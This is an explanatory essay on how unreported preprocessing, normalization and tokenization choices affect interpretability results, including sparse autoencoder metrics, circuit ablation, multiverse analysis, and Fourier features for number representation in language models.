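# How unreported preprocessing and tokenization choices change interpretability results

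## How text becomes an interpretability result, and where choices enter

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes internally, instead of judging it only by its outputs. A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. At each of its layers, it holds one vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for every piece of text it has taken in. Researchers call these vectors *activations* and search them for structure, such as a direction that corresponds to legal terms or a small group of components that together determine which name comes next.

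Before the analysis can start, researchers must decide which text to use, how to split it into tokens, how long each passage should be, which positions to discard and whether to rescale the numbers. Most of these decisions have several reasonable answers, and a different answer can produce a different finding, even though the decisions look routine. A choice is a *hidden degree of freedom* when readers can't see which setting the researchers used, or when nobody tested what another setting would have done.

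One short sentence, "Alice hugs Bob.", is enough to show where the choices come in.

### Choices built into the model

Before a language model processes text, a fixed procedure called the *tokenizer* cuts it into *tokens*, units from a set vocabulary that need not be single letters or whole words. Many models use *byte pair encoding* (BPE), an old compression algorithm that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to help translation systems handle words absent from their training data. BPE starts with single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps until it reaches a chosen number of merges.

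Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a tutorial from the company behind a widely used library of language models, has a worked example with a corpus of five words: "hug" (10 occurrences), "pug" (5), "pun" (12), "bun" (4) and "hugs" (5). The pair u+g occurs 20 times, more than any other, so it merges first. Next come u+n, with 16 occurrences, and h+ug, with 15. Here is what happens to the verb in the example sentence along the way:

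| Latest merge | "hugs" becomes |
|---|---|
| none (character split) | h · u · g · s |
| u + g | h · ug · s |
| u + n | h · ug · s |
| h + ug | hug · s |

In the same example, the fourth merge makes "pun". The pairs p+ug and hug+s then tie at five occurrences each, so whether "hugs" becomes a single token at the fifth merge depends on how the program breaks ties. Hugging Face warns that its tutorial code breaks ties differently from its library and so learns a different vocabulary from the same text.

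Real tokenizers differ in these ways on a larger scale. Sennrich and colleagues tried 59,500 merges in one version and 89,500 in a second version, in which the two languages shared a vocabulary. The tokenizer for GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model still widely used in interpretability research, starts from the 256 possible byte values instead of characters, so it can represent any symbol.

A character-level tokenizer splits "Alice hugs Bob." into 15 tokens. A tokenizer that has both names in its vocabulary but splits the verb produces five: "Alice", "hug", "s", "Bob" and the full stop. The model holds one activation per token, so the verb has four activations in the first case and two in the second. A researcher who wants "the activation for *hugs*" has to pick one or combine them.

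Researchers can't change a model's tokenizer or training text without retraining much or all of the model, but they do choose which model to study and how far to generalize their conclusions beyond it.

### Choices in collecting activations

Everything from here on is up to the researcher. Collecting activations means running text through the model, usually far more than one sentence. For one of its experiments, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the first 10,000 entries of the Pile, a public text collection, which gave about 7 million activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's public release of interpretability tools for its Gemma 2 models. Each tool used between 4 and 16 billion tokens, drawn from the same mix of text used to train an earlier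 Gemma.

The next step is to cut this text into passages of equal length. The number of tokens in each passage is the *context length*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, work done at OpenAI, used 64 tokens for all their experiments. The sample code in Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a popular open-source library named SAELens, has 256, and the ready-made data sets on the guide's list run from 128 to 8,192. The setting matters because a model computes each activation from the token at that position and all the tokens to its left in the same passage. Cut the text just before "Bob" and the activation for "Bob" contains no trace of Alice or the hug. With a 64-token limit, the researcher never sees an activation that draws on more than 64 tokens. (Decode Research advises that longer contexts give better results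 and slower training.)

Some tokens stand for no text. Many models expect a *BOS token*, a special marker at the beginning of a sequence. Researchers can put one at the start of every passage or every document, or leave it out. Decode Research's sample settings put a BOS token at the start of each passage but not at the start of each document within it, and they separate documents with an end-of-sequence marker. Short passages may also need *padding*, filler tokens that bring them to the required length.

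Researchers choose separately whether to feed these special tokens to the model and whether to include their activations in the data. Lieberum and colleagues discarded activations from positions that held a BOS token, an end marker, or padding. Under that rule, "Alice hugs Bob." with a BOS token in front enters the model as six tokens but yields five activations. The BOS token still influenced those five, because the model could use it when computing them.

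The researcher runs the passage through the model, which is called the *forward pass*, and has to choose where to copy the activations, the numbers the model computes along the way. Gao and colleagues copied them from layer 8 of the small version of GPT-2, three quarters of the way through, and from five sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 family. In both cases they used the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer adds to and that carries information to later layers. Lieberum and colleagues copied activations from three places in every layer of two Gemma 2 models: the residual stream, the output of the attention heads (the parts that move information between positions) and the output of the MLP (the part that works on each position separately).

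The last choice in collection is *activation normalization*, which means shifting or rescaling activations before training or scoring anything on them. Gao and colleagues took each activation separately, subtracted the mean of its entries and rescaled the result to length one. Lieberum and colleagues divided all the activations by a single fixed number, chosen to make the average squared length one. They did this because raw activations differ in size by orders of magnitude between parts of a model, and they wanted the same training settings to work everywhere.

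The two recipes give different results. Suppose one token has the activation (3, 1) and another has (30, 10). Gao's recipe turns both into (0.71, −0.71), which removes the tenfold difference in size. Lieberum's divides both by about 22.5, which gives (0.13, 0.04) and (1.33, 0.44) and keeps the difference. The choice matters most for a model with *massive activations*, unusually large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, because one fixed number then has to scale both the tokens with extreme values and the ordinary ones.

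### The sparse autoencoder

By now "Alice hugs Bob." is five vectors. A single entry in such a vector rarely means anything by itself, and a popular way to find parts that do is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation out of a few learned directions at a time. In the basic version, as Gao and colleagues write it, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

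Here $x$ is the activation. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, multiplies by a matrix, adds another offset and applies ReLU, which sets every negative result to zero. The result, $z$, has one entry for each learned direction and is usually much longer than $x$. The decoder then sums these directions, each weighted by its entry in $z$, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each learned direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and is called a *feature*, and the whole set is called the *dictionary*. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned direction a "latent" and reserve "feature" for whatever concept the model itself may use, but most writers use "feature" for both.

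Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the entries of $z$, and it pushes the autoencoder to use few features at once. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error. The two terms grow at different rates as activations get larger, so the same $\lambda$ balances them differently when the activations are larger. Gao and colleagues objected that the L1 penalty also shrinks the features that should be active. They proposed TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the rest to zero, and trains on the reconstruction error alone. Lieberum and colleagues used a third design, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of active features instead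 of the sum of their values.

### Choices in scoring

Three numbers turn up in nearly every paper on sparse autoencoders. *L0* is the average number of features active on a token, so a low L0 means a sparse description. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error from always answering with the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean of } \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\text{mean of } \|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

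A score of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of one means it is no better than the average. The last number is the *rise in next-token loss*. The researcher stops the forward pass at the chosen layer, replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the model predicts text. The loss for one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "Bob" a probability of 0.5 with the true activation and 0.4 with the reconstruction, the loss on that token rises by $\ln(0.5/0.4)$, about 0.22.

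These definitions leave the evaluation text and preprocessing unspecified. Lieberum and colleagues scored on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens and masked the special tokens. Gao and colleagues kept their 64-token passages and measured reconstruction error after rescaling every activation to the same length. If the two groups reported the same FVU, it would be little evidence that their results agree, because the passages, the rescaling and the models all differ.

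An autoencoder's score also depends on what it is compared with. Several earlier groups had measured the rise in loss relative to the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Gao and colleagues pointed out that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. Their own largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, scores 98.2% on that scale. They also estimated that training a model to predict text as well as GPT-4 does with this autoencoder's reconstruction in place would take about 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. Both figures are correct, but each alone would give a reader a very different impression of the same autoencoder.

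Scores for how understandable a feature is have the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues scored features automatically. A language model reads passages where a feature is active, writes a description, and uses it to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features of one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57. Gao and colleagues worry that this kind of scoring favors descriptions that are too broad. In their example, a feature responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" gets a high score.

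A more modest tool is the *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 yes-or-no data sets. For each one, they trained a probe on each autoencoder feature separately and kept the best result. This takes little compute, but they acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which properties a good dictionary should contain.

### Circuits and ablation

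Features describe what a model represents at one place. A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. The standard test is *ablation*, which means replacing a component's output and seeing how the model's output changes. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt. When Cunningham and colleagues ablated a single feature that was active on apostrophes, the main effect was that the model became less likely to predict "s" as the next token, as expected if the feature helps with words like "let's".

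They also tried replacement values from another prompt, on a task known as indirect object identification. The prompt has Alice and Bob go to a store, after which Alice gives a snack to somebody, and the right continuation is "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a variant with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the strength $\bar{c}_j$ of each feature $j$. Then they ran the original prompt and edited each activation:

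$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{c}_j - c_j)\, f_j .$$

Here $c_j$ is the feature's strength on the original prompt, $f_j$ is its direction, and $F$ is the set of features under test. If $F$ contains the right features, the model's predictions should move to those for the Vanessa prompt. A search algorithm ranked the features by usefulness over a test set of 50 examples. It took fewer sparse features than principal components to get equally close to the target predictions. (Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, starting with *PC1*, the direction of greatest variation.) This is decent evidence for the features, but the sparser dictionaries rebuilt activations less accurately, so even a complete swap left the model's predictions further from the target. The search also treated features in the same layer as independent, so it produced a ranked list rather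 than a full circuit with connections.

To test a full circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure its *faithfulness*, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. If the full model prefers "Bob" to "Alice" by a margin of 4 and the circuit alone prefers it by 3, one simple measure would put faithfulness at 75%. But the 3 depends on what the researcher put in place of the ablated parts, which prompts they averaged over, and their choice of margin over some other measure of behaviour. Researchers have tested one GPT-2 circuit under thousands of combinations of such options.

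### Researcher degrees of freedom

Psychologists encountered this problem before interpretability took its present form. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, introduced the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the many decisions involved in collecting and analysing data, such as whether to gather more, which observations to drop and which measures to combine. Researchers seldom settle all of these beforehand. They try a few options and report what worked, generally in good faith. In roughly 30 articles on reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found "too fast" defined as the fastest 2.5% of responses, as more than two standard deviations below the mean, or as under 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is wrong, and the decision to drop beginning-of-sequence (BOS) tokens is a similar choice.

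To show how misleading an analysis can be, "False-Positive Psychology" set out to prove something false. Twenty undergraduates listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece. After a statistical adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group came out nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The data were real and the test was standard, but the result came from the freedom to choose how to analyze the data.

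The arithmetic behind this is simple. A conventional test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect to find. If a researcher runs $k$ independent tests and would be happy with any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

which is 14% for three tests and 40% for ten. Tests on the same data are rarely independent, and that softens the blow. In simulations by Simmons and colleagues, three tests on two related measures gave a false positive 9.5% of the time, not 14%. Combining four common freedoms took the rate to 60.7%.

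In interpretability, alternative settings usually share a model and much of the data, so their results tend to agree more than independent tests would, and the formula overstates the risk for a given number of tries. Many interpretability findings are a score or a labelled feature with no significance test, but the selection effect doesn't require one. If ten settings give ten somewhat noisy faithfulness scores and the paper reports only the best one, that score will be too high on average.

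Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy. In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues suggested a more laborious one in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They recommended running the same analysis on every data set that could reasonably be constructed from the raw data, and tried this on a published claim that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners. The original analysis had found the effect with p = 0.012, but only seven of the 120 defensible versions of the data gave a significant result.

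Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn later developed a related method, specification curve analysis, which orders the results of all the versions from smallest to largest and tests them jointly. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, revisit its best-known example, the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The analysis had 1,728 versions, and the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers. The term *multiverse analysis* now commonly covers both methods, in which researchers run a study under every combination of defensible choices and check how often, and under which choices, each conclusion appears.

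The weakness of a multiverse analysis is that researchers can disagree about which alternatives are "defensible". Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, describe two groups who ran specification curves on the same data about teenagers and digital technology, but disagreed about which analyses to include and reached opposite conclusions. A blog post with nearly the same title, *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026), sets a demanding standard. It says the alternatives should be truly arbitrary, "as if we have a flat prior over their plausibility", meaning there is no reason to favour one over another. Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating a result as more likely to be true because it appears in most versions, since someone had to choose the versions and many of them are nearly identical.

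Different versions of an analysis may not test the same thing. For example, setting a component to zero tests what happens when the model loses it completely, while substituting its average output tests what happens when the model loses only the part that varies from prompt to prompt. If a circuit passes one test and fails the other, the circuit may be fragile, or the two tests may measure different things. A multiverse analysis can show where results disagree, but researchers still have to interpret the disagreement.

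### What a reader can find out

The harm a hidden choice does depends partly on where the researchers recorded it. In the worst case, the setting appears in neither the paper nor public code. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) ran into this problem in *ForkSCOPE* when they tried to catalogue every decision in a project where many teams analysed the same football data. Their method needs a script, and they could use only 19 of the 31 human teams. If one of the other 12 teams left a decision out of its write-up, that decision can't be recovered.

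More often, the setting is only in the code or a library's defaults. Balaji and colleagues measured this too, using 204 analyses by AI agents and the 19 by humans. From the prose alone, they could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI reports and 53% in the human ones. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the text. These figures come from ordinary data analysis of a single data set, so they are at best weak evidence about interpretability papers.

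The SAELens library stores each autoencoder's training configuration in a file that anyone can open, which is good practice. Decode Research also tells newcomers that the defaults may not be optimal and suggests starting with values copied from somebody else's autoencoder. This is reasonable advice for getting something to work, but it means that researchers can carry a context length or normalization rule from one project to the next without reconsidering it.

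In the remaining case, researchers state a setting but never vary it, so readers can't tell whether it affected the results. This case is the easiest to overlook because the paper looks complete. Gao and colleagues report a context length of 64 tokens. They vary the number of features, the number active at once, the learning rate and the size of the model under study, but not the context length. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled their activations in batches of about a million before training. They write that a perfect shuffle would probably not have helped much, "but this was not systematically checked".

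## Number tokenization and the periodic features found in language models

Tokenizers split numbers in different ways. GPT-3's BPE tokenizer has single tokens for many but not all three-digit numbers, and Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no clear pattern in which ones are missing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one, two or three digits, and they split longer numbers into chunks of three from the left. The first two generations of Llama give each digit its own token. Newer Llama models use tokens of up to three digits, while Qwen models use single digits, according to Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. So the number 100 is one token in Llama 3, three in Gemma and Qwen, and four in Mistral and Phi, which add a token for the leading space (table in *Categorical Perception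 in Large Language Model Hidden States*, 2026).

Several of the best-known findings about how language models do arithmetic come from models whose tokens can contain multiple digits, and some of those findings depend on that tokenization.

### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

An *embedding* is the vector a model looks up for a token before the first layer. To search for periodic structure, researchers line up the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and treat each entry of the vector as a signal that varies with the number. A Fourier transform splits this signal into waves of different periods. If an entry is high for even numbers and low for odd ones, the spectrum has a spike at period 2. If the entry depends on the last digit, the spectrum can have spikes at period 10 and at simple fractions of it, such as 5, 2.5 and 2.

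Neel Nanda and colleagues popularized this kind of evidence with *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They studied a small network trained on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network's embeddings had significant weight at only six frequencies. They took this as their first line of evidence that the network added numbers with an algorithm based on waves.

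Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, extended the idea to models trained on ordinary text. The number embeddings of GPT-2 XL had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and other pretrained models showed similar patterns. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on sums of numbers up to 260, where it reached 99.7% accuracy, and then filtered waves out of the outputs of its attention and MLP layers. Accuracy fell to 27.1% when they removed the waves with short periods and to 5.9% when they removed those with long periods. The long waves gave the rough size of the answer, and the short ones determined details such as whether it was even.

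A year later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted an explicit shape to the activations for a number $a$:

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots\,\big]^{\top}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

Here $C$ is a fitted matrix. The formula describes a line plus several circles, which together make a generalized helix. They tested it in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by running a prompt with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activation with the fitted activation for the right one. This raised the model's score for the right answer by 7.21. Using the real activation raised it by 8.34, and using the same number of principal components raised it by 6.13.

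An appendix by Kantamneni and Tegmark gives a small example of how a preprocessing choice can change a result. They analysed 360 numbers because 360 has many divisors, which makes periodic structure easier to study. When they used 361, the spike at period 2 disappeared. The Fourier transform of $N$ numbers measures only periods of the form $N/k$ for whole $k$, which include 2 when $N$ is 360 but not when $N$ is 361. They reported this, called the Fourier analysis preliminary, and kept period 2 because their causal tests supported it. A reader who saw only one of the two spectra could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

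### Spikes without separable classes

In *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the four researchers behind the GPT-2 XL work and Mikhail Belkin tested whether a spike means what people had assumed. They trained several kinds of model, each with roughly 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, so each number from 0 to 999 had one token and one embedding.

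They measured two things. One was the spectrum, computed from the embeddings $e(n)$ as

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\, \exp(-2\pi i \nu n).$$

The other was whether a linear probe could read the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from the embedding of $n$. For $T = 10$ the remainder is simply the last digit. Chance accuracy is 50% for $T = 2$ but 10% for $T = 10$, so they reported Cohen's kappa, which puts all values of $T$ on one scale:

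$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

Kappa is 0 for a probe at chance and 1 (100%) for a perfect probe. A mod-10 probe with 87% accuracy has a kappa of about 85%.

The spikes appeared in transformers, in newer recurrent models such as Mamba, and in word vectors from GloVe and FastText, which predate large language models. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appeared even without a model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

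The probes distinguished these systems. The Transformer scored 96 for mod 2 and 85 for mod 10. Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 95 and 78. The raw counts and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance, although the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer.

Fu and colleagues give a theorem to explain how this can happen. Write $\Phi_T$ for the total power at period $T$ and its fractions:

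$$\Phi_T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{T-1} \|F_{\ell/T}\|^2 .$$

If $\Phi_T$ is zero, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, so a probe that relies on differences between averages can't distinguish the remainders. Power at these frequencies is therefore necessary for such a probe to work, but it isn't sufficient, because $\Phi_T$ doesn't measure how widely individual embeddings vary around the averages.

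The proof uses embeddings with a single entry. Write each number as $n = r + mT$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts the full blocks of $T$ below it, and set

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

With $T = 10$, $N = 1000$, $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, the number 347 has $r = 7$ and $m = 34$, so its embedding is 7.034. Every number that ends in 7 falls between 7 and 7.099, and nine cuts along the line separate all ten last digits. If $B$ is 10 instead, the embedding of 347 is 347, and the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 a hundred times along the line. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so it classifies at most 10.9% of the numbers correctly. But $\Phi_{10}$ is 8,250 in both cases, because changing $B$ shifts every class average by the same amount.

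In this example, however, when $B$ is exactly 10, the spectrum slopes down smoothly, with no peak at period 10. The theorem concerns the amount of power at certain frequencies, which is a weaker property than "spike" usually means. Fu and colleagues also plot a version with $A = 5$ and $B = 31$, where a peak remains and accuracy still falls close to chance.

Ordinary noise can produce the same mismatch. The transform pools 100 numbers for each last digit, so it can detect a small difference between averages. The probe has to classify each number individually, so a small difference helps little if the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit vary a lot. The LSTM's embeddings did, and they varied far more in some directions than in others. A standard measure of the best possible separation between last digits was about a hundred times smaller for the LSTM than for the Transformer.

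Recurrent networks can learn last digits. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, to the LSTM, kappa rose from chance to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10. The original LSTM lacked these connections and was also smaller than the other models (232 million parameters against about 320 million).

### What the training text contributes

If raw counts are enough to produce the spikes, something else in the text must produce the separable classes. To find out what, Fu and colleagues kept the Transformer, the optimizer and the tokenizer fixed and damaged the training data in controlled ways. The spectrum hardly changed in any condition. The probes changed a great deal:

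| Change to the training data | Kappa for mod 10 |
|---|---|
| none (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| at most 8 number tokens per segment | 77.2 |
| at most 2 number tokens per segment | 53.0 |
| at most 1 number token per segment | 45.0 |
| numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
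| every number redrawn at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

For the context-length runs they cut each 1,024-token sequence into separate windows. With a window of two, a token can draw on only one neighbour, and the mod-10 probe still reaches 40.6. Longer windows help steadily, and the step from 64 to 1,024 tokens still adds 13 points. (This is the context the model itself trains on, a different setting from the context length used to collect activations for a sparse autoencoder.)

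To test how sequence packing matters, the researchers limited how many numbers could share a segment by changing which tokens could attend to each other. Even when each number was alone with the surrounding words, the mod-10 probe reached 45.0 and the mod-2 probe 85.9. Words near a number therefore carry a lot of information about its last digit, and other numbers nearby add more. The two effects are hard to separate completely, since a segment with fewer numbers is usually shorter, and a shorter window usually contains fewer numbers.

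Each reported score is an average over 30 runs of the probe. This average gives little indication of how much kappa would change if someone pretrained the same model again, so I would not draw any conclusion from the gap between 51.7 and 53.0.

The optimizer, the rule that updates a model's weights during training, also matters. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, a common choice, with the newer Muon. The Transformer's mod-10 kappa was 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with AdamW. For Mamba-2, another recurrent model, Muon gave the lower kappa, 76.7 compared with 80.1 for AdamW. The spectra looked nearly identical throughout.

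### Why the tokenizer matters

All of these models learned from general text with one tokenizer. Looking at a model trained only on addition helps show what the tokenizer does.

Take 123,654 + 456,789 = 580,443. With three-digit tokens the model reads 123 | 654 and 456 | 789 and has to produce 580 | 443. On the right, 654 + 789 is 1,443, which leaves 443 and carries 1. On the left, 123 + 456 + 1 is 580. Each output token follows the same rule,

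$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000,$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the matching tokens of the two inputs. Since 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, a remainder modulo 1,000 also fixes the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The models in these experiments use the same vectors to read number tokens and to predict them, so pressure on the outputs acts directly on the embeddings.

If every number in the problem is a single token, as in 347 + 231 = 578, and no sum exceeds 999, the addition never wraps around. The training examples would be the same if the rule were addition modulo 1,111, so they don't particularly favor organizing numbers by last digit.

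Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on two addition tasks, with two optimizers and two random seeds. On sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the spectra had sharp spikes and the probes for mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimizers. On three-digit sums, the spectra varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. Models trained with AdamW learned to solve new three-digit sums with only one of the two seeds, and did so suddenly.

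That comparison changes more than the tokens. Three-digit addition has only about 500,000 distinct problems, and the models saw each one roughly a thousand times. A cleaner test used six-digit addition for both models and changed the tokenizer. The spikes and separable classes appeared with three-digit tokens, but neither appeared with a tokenizer that made most six-digit numbers single tokens. This is the best evidence that the tokenizer is responsible, although the second tokenizer also needs a far larger vocabulary.

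The number base also affects which features appear. After training on base-10 addition, probes were perfect for mod 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they were perfect for mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 they stayed at chance, and the spectral peaks fell at arbitrary places. Fu and colleagues point out that arithmetic modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and 5, and arithmetic modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but arithmetic modulo 16 has no such split. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with the argument from divisibility. That argument alone would predict at least a good mod-2 probe in base 16, because a sum modulo 16 also determines whether the number is even.

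The modulo-1,000 rule also assumes that the chunks line up from the right, which they don't in many real models. Singh and Strouse use the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Chunked from the left, this becomes 830 | 208 | 0 plus 352 | 945 | 6 equals 118 | 315 | 36, and no output token is the sum of the corresponding input tokens. Commas force chunking from the right, which gives 8 | 302 | 080 plus 3 | 529 | 456 equals 11 | 831 | 536, where every output token is that sum. With eight worked examples in the prompt, adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, but extra tokens that left the chunks unchanged did not help. A paper that reports only "three-digit tokens" therefore leaves out the chunking direction, which can affect a model's arithmetic.

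### Arithmetic circuits with single-digit and multi-digit tokens

The same question applies to circuits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for separate groups of MLP neurons that handle the hundreds, tens and units of a sum. They scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguished the digit sums at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units, and kept the neurons above a threshold.

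Each group of neurons was tested by swapping its activations between two prompts. For example, while the model computes 347 + 231 = 578, its units neurons are given their activations from 261 + 512 = 773. If those neurons control only the units digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens, swaps in the units, tens and hundreds groups produced the intended hybrid answer in 51%, 33% and 68.5% of cases. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. When a swap should have created a carry, the model usually changed the target digit but not the next one, so carries probably depend on some other part of the network.

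These effects are causal, but the groups are large. In Llama 3 8B, a group contained on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer. The researchers also tried seven thresholds and reported the best one for each group, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

In Gemma 2 9B, which has single-digit tokens, the hundreds group included 70–90% of the MLP neurons in each layer and lasted to the end of the network. A tens group was large in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank drastically, and there was no units group. Baeumel and colleagues attribute the difference from Llama to what each model has to produce next. After "347 + 231 =", Llama must produce 578 as a single token, while Gemma needs to produce only the 5 and can compute the other digits later. The brief tens group may serve to check for a carry.

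Llama and Gemma differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. It also can't separate how a model reads numbers from how it writes them. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, addressed both problems by training small Transformers on three-digit addition in four versions, one for each combination of input and output format (single digits or whole numbers). They wrote all numbers units first, so that no digit depended on a later one.

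They then probed the activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. In both versions with single-digit outputs, a linear probe could read only the first answer digit, and its accuracy on the others stayed near chance. All three digits were readable by the last layer in both versions with whole-number outputs. Input tokenization made little difference to this pattern.

Input format had some effect on accuracy. Among the best checkpoints with whole-number outputs, models given numbers as separate digits got 98.9% of sums right, and models given whole numbers got 85.3%. The claim that output format matters most is therefore better supported for what the probes can read than for how well the models add.

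With the numbers written in the usual order, the first digit could depend on a carry from the next one. The probe's accuracy on the second digit rose from 0.11 to 0.29 in models that read and wrote single digits, and from 0.12 to 0.69 in models that read whole numbers and wrote single digits. This fits the explanation of Gemma's short-lived tens group, but the experiment used tiny models, and nobody has run the same four-way test on a large one.

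The same paper includes a survey of 120 papers on numerical reasoning from four language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how their models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens, without mentioning the difference.

### Which earlier claims survive

A spike at period 10 in a spectrum can come entirely from how often people write each number, so the spike alone can't show that a model has organized numbers by last digit. This weakens the earlier work's reasoning more than its conclusions. Fu and colleagues ran their probes on GPT-2 XL, the model in which Zhou and colleagues had found the spikes, and got a kappa of 99.8 for mod 2, 98.4 for mod 5 and 99.4 for mod 10. Seven other pretrained models, from the smallest GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, also scored above 98 on all three.

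Whether a model trained from scratch on addition learns Fourier features depends partly on whether the sums fit in a single token. Zhou and colleagues found no Fourier features in a GPT-2 XL model trained this way and concluded that pretraining was crucial for them. But they had limited the inputs to 260 so that every sum would fit in a single GPT-2 token. Fu and colleagues, also without pretraining, found no Fourier features with single-token sums but did find them with multi-token sums.

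Other claims hold for fewer models than the papers' titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models that each represent every number in the test problems as a single token, and they note that Gemma 2 must need additional steps to combine its digits. *Modular Arithmetic* presents digit-position circuits as independent of tokenization, but its evidence for three separate circuits comes only from models with multi-digit tokens. The embedding spectrum of 0 to 999 can't be computed for a model with single-digit tokens, because it has only ten number embeddings.

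The evidence that models *use* periodic features has held up well because it never depended on spectra alone. It also includes the filtering and helix experiments. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) added to this evidence by tracing neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit of a sum and whether the sum is even. These neurons are part of the model's circuit for adding numbers up to 99.

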